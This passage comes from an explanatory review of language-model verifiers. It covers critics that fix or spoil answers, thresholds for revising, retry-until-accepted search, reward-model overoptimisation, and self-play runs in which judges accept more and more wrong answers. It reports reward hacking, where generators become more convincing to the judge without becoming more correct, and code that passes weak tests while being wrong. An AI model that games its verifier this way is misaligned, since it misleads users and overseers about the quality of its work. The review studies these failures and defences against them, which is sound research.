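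| Critic | Right before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7 | 1 of 23 | 2 of 7 | 6 | 13% |
| Trained on its own successful critiques | 7 | 4 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 10 | 55% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7 | 9 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 15 | 73% |
| Trained on critiques by the full DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 6 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 12 | 65% |

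During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o scored how well the model reflected on its own reasoning. A reflection that rejected a correct step or approved a wrong one could score at most 2 out of 10. Repairs clearly became more common with training, but damage fell by only one problem.

The critic would also have done better by solving the problems itself, apparently because reading flawed solutions misled it. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 55.6% of the problems alone, but only 20.0% were right after it corrected the other model's solutions. After reinforcement learning, it solved 63.1% alone, and 50.0% were right after its corrections.

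Developers can also train the generator to resist bad criticism. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolated how the generator responds by using stock messages instead of critiques written by a model. The messages challenged an answer, asked for a check or expressed approval. On biology questions, Qwen3-max, a large commercial model, changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 9.5% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. On chemistry questions, it changed 0.8% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 4.4% of its wrong answers.

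The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B with different rewards. The rates below come from their averages over three science tests.

| Training | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 5.9% | 46% |
| Reward for a right final answer | 7.1% | 8.3% | 46% |
| Reward for how the answer changed | 15.2% | 3.6% | 81% |
| The same, with another model settling the final answer | 25.4% | 9.8% | 72% |

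Rewarding right final answers made the model change more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so it gained almost nothing. The better reward gave 1 point for fixing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for leaving a wrong one uncorrected and −1 for making a right one wrong. The model therefore scored 1.6 points more for keeping a right answer than for making it wrong, compared with 1.1 more for fixing a wrong answer than for leaving it.

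Xu and colleagues got their highest accuracy with the last version, in which another model reads the candidate answers and picks one. This suited their generator, which was right less than half the time. At the same rates, the accuracy of a generator that is right 75% of the time would fall to 74.0% with the extra model but rise to 76.1% without it.

### When to keep the original answer

The simplest safeguard is to keep the original answer whenever the critic approves it. In *Double-Checker* (2025), each critique includes a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the system ignores the revision if the verdict is "correct". This doesn't protect right answers that the critic mistakenly marks as incorrect.

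A system can also revise only the answers it has low confidence in. It should revise an answer only if the chance that the original is right is below the break-even point, *r*/(*r* + *d*). This threshold is 13% with Wang and colleagues' untrained critic and 73% with their best critic. The rule assumes that the repair and damage rates do not vary with confidence, which a developer would need to check.

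A confidence rule can block good revisions as well as bad ones. Zhang separates the rule's gain over never revising from its gain over always revising. Suppose revising 100 answers would fix nine wrong ones and spoil four correct ones, a net gain of five. A rule that allows five of the good revisions and one of the bad ones has a net gain of four. This is better than never revising but worse than always revising, because the rule blocks four good revisions and only three bad ones.

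Choosing better which answers to revise may also bring little further improvement. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) compared a learned rule for making this choice with one that used the answer key to revise only wrong answers. Average accuracy over four reasoning models and six tests was 55.3% with the learned rule and 55.9% with the answer key. Most of the remaining errors in that system were ones that revision failed to fix.

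Strict rules like those in *CounterRefine* do very little damage but leave most wrong answers unchanged. A rule can even be so strict that it never acts, and a small experiment may not reveal this. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), three verifier-based rules made no replacements in 60 decisions on GSM8K. On another set of questions, the rule could reach only four wrong answers, so even a perfect rule would have failed the statistical test, which required six changes. Five changes would not have been enough, even if all were improvements, because chance alone would produce a result that lopsided in either direction 6.25% of the time, above the usual 5% limit.

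*The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a way to compare thresholds without generating new answers for each one. The model revises every answer once, and the researchers then calculate which answers each threshold would have kept or changed. They require at least 60 right and 60 wrong first answers. They count formatting repairs separately, because a revision can score higher just by putting the same answer into a form that the grading program can read.

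## What happens when answers are selected or trained to satisfy the verifier?

Researchers usually measure a verifier's acceptance rates on a generator's ordinary answers. A system may then search many answers for one the verifier accepts, or train the generator to score higher. Both methods favour right answers, but they also favour wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. With more searching or training, these wrong answers can make up a growing share of those accepted. The toxicity experiments that used Perspective both to guide rewriting and to grade the result ran the same risk.

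### Retrying until the verifier accepts

The simplest search draws one answer at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On hard problems, where the generator is right 5% of the time, the verifier accepts on average 4.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones out of every 100, so only 32% of accepted answers are right. Drawing more answers doesn't change that share, because each new answer has the same chances as the last. On easy problems, where the generator is right 80% of the time, 97% of accepted answers are right.

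The table assumes equal numbers of easy and hard problems. If the verifier rejects every attempt, the system gives no answer.

| Attempts allowed | Problems answered | Given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 87% |
| 3 | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65% |

Most easy problems get an accepted answer within one or two attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where accepted answers are usually wrong. Unlimited retrying is still more accurate than a single unchecked answer, which would be right 42.5% of the time, but it cannot raise accuracy over all the problems above 65%. This limit would not exist if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer.

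In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on programming tasks, using models from 2024 and earlier. Their verifier was the set of unit tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. A unit test runs a program on a given input and checks the output. The researchers used the larger set of tests in HumanEval+ to find out which accepted programs really worked. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

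Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The programs that passed only the original tests also followed style and layout instructions less well than the correct ones did.

The researchers then gave each right program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and did not count the computation used. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. At lower penalties, the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

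Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B helps explain the low limits. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These figures imply an accuracy of 56% with one attempt and 72% with unlimited attempts. Of the tasks whose first program is rejected, 83% are hard. By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than correct. People wrote the tests in this experiment, and tests written by a language model might also reject correct programs.

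### When the score rises and quality falls

With retrying, the accuracy of accepted answers to a given problem stays constant. With best-of-N selection, accuracy can fall as the pool of candidate answers grows. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, it fell once the pool grew beyond 400 solutions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Their verifiers were reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large one. They then used a small model's score either to pick the best of *n* answers or to train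 the generator by reinforcement learning. With both methods, true quality first rose and later fell as the small model's score kept rising.

They described the gain in true quality with two formulas, one for each method:

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the generator's original ones. For best-of-*n* selection, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality improves by 0.83 standard deviations for the best of 10 answers and 1.00 for the best of 100. The improvement then shrinks to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.81 for the best of 10,000. The researchers chose the best-of-*n*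 formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

Random error alone would not produce this decline. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal spread, average quality rises half as much as the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it stops helping.

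Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, held up better under optimization. A larger generator made little difference, since true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the original generator for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Penalizing that distance had much the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used newer models to measure how much verifiers benefit from more training data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each verifier chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and the researchers recorded which pool size gave the highest true score.

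That highest gain grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would raise it by only 41%. For the smallest verifier, a formula based on log *M* fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiment used the true scores to find the best pool size, so an operator would need some answers of known quality to do the same.

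### Training a model on its own verdicts

Training can go further than search, because it changes the kinds of errors that the generator makes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with self-play, in which one model both writes and judges the answers. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from GSM8K.
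2. The same model judges each answer without seeing a reference answer.
3. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The process ran twice. The instructions suppressed the generator's usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors for the judge to catch. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge still accepted about 96% of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. As a result, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from about 28% to 21%, barely above the generator's overall accuracy.

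The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before, with a clear structure and faulty arithmetic, so length and format do not explain the new errors. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. The earlier widening of the gap therefore came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

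Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers, although they had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

After self-play, the three judges on the panel unanimously accepted 581 of the wrong answers, more than the roughly 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Using the whole panel as the reward raised its false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%, and raised that of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

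Gaps this large are possible only when the generator is often wrong. If a generator is right 90% of the time, even a judge that accepts everything overstates its accuracy by only 10 points. When the Qwen3 models could reason normally, they were right 76% to 88% of the time before self-play, and the gap afterwards was 9 to 13 points. The outcome also varied between runs. With Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

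Selecting answers without further training can produce a similar gap between the verifier's approval and actual correctness. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them without running them. It approved randomly chosen programs at a rate 20 percentage points higher than their pass rate on hidden unit tests. Selecting the program it preferred from each set of 16 widened the gap to 59 points but raised the pass rate only from 27% to 29%.

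### Solving the problem before judging

In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it worked out its own answer first. Zhou initially told the judge, Qwen3-4B, to recompute each solution and reject it if uncertain, but it still accepted 72% of wrong answers after self-play. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, it accepted 1.2%. When it solved the problem without seeing the generator's answer, it accepted about the same share of wrong answers and still accepted 97% of right ones.

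A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. When this kind of judge provided the reward in self-play, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

The reward stopped the inflation, but accuracy still did not improve. The judge, which could reason before answering, solved 93% of the problems itself, so a user would have done better to take the judge's answers. In the repeat with Gemma, the solving judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so some of the improvement there may come from the extra reasoning.

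The method also requires a capable judge and answers that a program can compare. On the programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap at 16 programs fell from 38 to 23 points when it wrote its own solution first. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

### Verifiers that write critiques

A verifier that explains its judgement may be harder to mislead than one that only gives a score. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a verifier, Critic-RM, from Llama 3.1 70B. The model wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if the answer that people preferred, or that was known to be right, had the higher average score. They then had the model either summarise its critiques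 or pick the best two, and trained it to write critiques and to score an answer after reading its own critique.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a verifier prefers the better of two answers, Critic-RM was right 89.6% or 90.5% of the time, depending on how it refined the critiques. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data was right 86.4% of the time. The paper's headline improvement of 3.7% to 7.3% is relative. The lower figure is measured against the ordinary reward model, and the upper against Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model with no special training as a judge. An earlier critique-writing design, CLoud, reached 87.6% on the same data, so filtering the critiques probably contributed much of the gain.

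These results cover preferences between existing answers, including answers to maths and safety prompts, but do not measure resistance to optimisation. The researchers also used Critic-RM to choose among 16 answers on MT-Bench, a test of general assistance, and it chose better answers than the ordinary reward model did. But choosing among 16 answers puts little optimisation pressure on a verifier, and the main experiments did not train a generator on Critic-RM's scores. There is some reason to expect a benefit under optimisation, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on ordinary comparisons resist optimisation equally well.

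Unlike DeepSeekMath-V2's second verifier, which checks whether objections are real, Critic-RM's filter mainly checks scores against the preference labels.

### Retraining the verifier as the generator changes

If quality falls because the generator's answers have become unfamiliar to the verifier, developers can label some of the new answers and retrain the verifier on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated the possible benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the training into *k* equal stages and use a new reward model for each, the final gain in true quality is

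*d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

Four stages would thus add β*d* log 4, or about 1.4β*d*, compared with one. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. With α unchanged, retraining would not remove the loss from random error. The researchers did not run this experiment. Aouad and colleagues' results do not settle the question either, because their extra comparisons all came from the original generator.

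In prover-verifier training, a generator (the prover) learns to write solutions that a less capable verifier can check, and the two models train against each other. The aim is a balance in which the verifier can reliably tell whether the prover's reasoning is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) applied this idea to school maths. The paper found a tension between solving problems well and writing solutions that are easy to check, and proposed the training as a way to manage it.

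*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes splitting the prover's job between two models. A solver learns only to find right answers, and a translator rewrites its solutions so that the verifier can check them. The paper reports stable training without the usual loss of accuracy, known as the legibility tax. The translator must be faithful to the solver's solution, since a clear explanation of different reasoning would not help anyone check the original.

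### Keeping a second verifier for evaluation

A verifier kept out of selection and training, like the independent classifier needed for a fair toxicity test, can reveal overoptimisation but not prevent it. In the programming experiment, the original HumanEval tests would have marked every accepted program as correct. The larger test set exposed the errors because it contained inputs that the original tests lacked.

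Evaluating with a model that was not used in training does not always reveal the problem. In self-play against the panel, Qwen3-14B had no part in the reward, yet its false acceptance rate rose by 29 points. If developers had relied on it for evaluation, they would have seen apparent progress while true accuracy stayed the same. Zhou detected the problem by comparing final answers with an answer key that neither the generator nor the judge had access to. For open-ended text, people could check a random sample of the trained generator's answers. If developers use those results to choose between versions of the generator, they need a new sample for the final measurement.

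### Pressure on factual answers

None of these experiments tests a defence on factual claims. The closest is a self-play run on TruthfulQA, where Qwen3-4B began with 89.3% truthful answers. After the run, the judge's acceptance rate was about 4 points below the share of truthful answers, so the judge did not overstate truthfulness. But with so few false answers at the start, it could have overstated truthfulness by at most 10.7 points. A harder test would use a generator that is often wrong, for example about obscure people.

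Training on a verifier's scores can make answers more truthful, as it did with FENCE, the critic that checks claims against search results. But that training used a limited set of scored answers, and the results do not show whether the gains would last through many more rounds.
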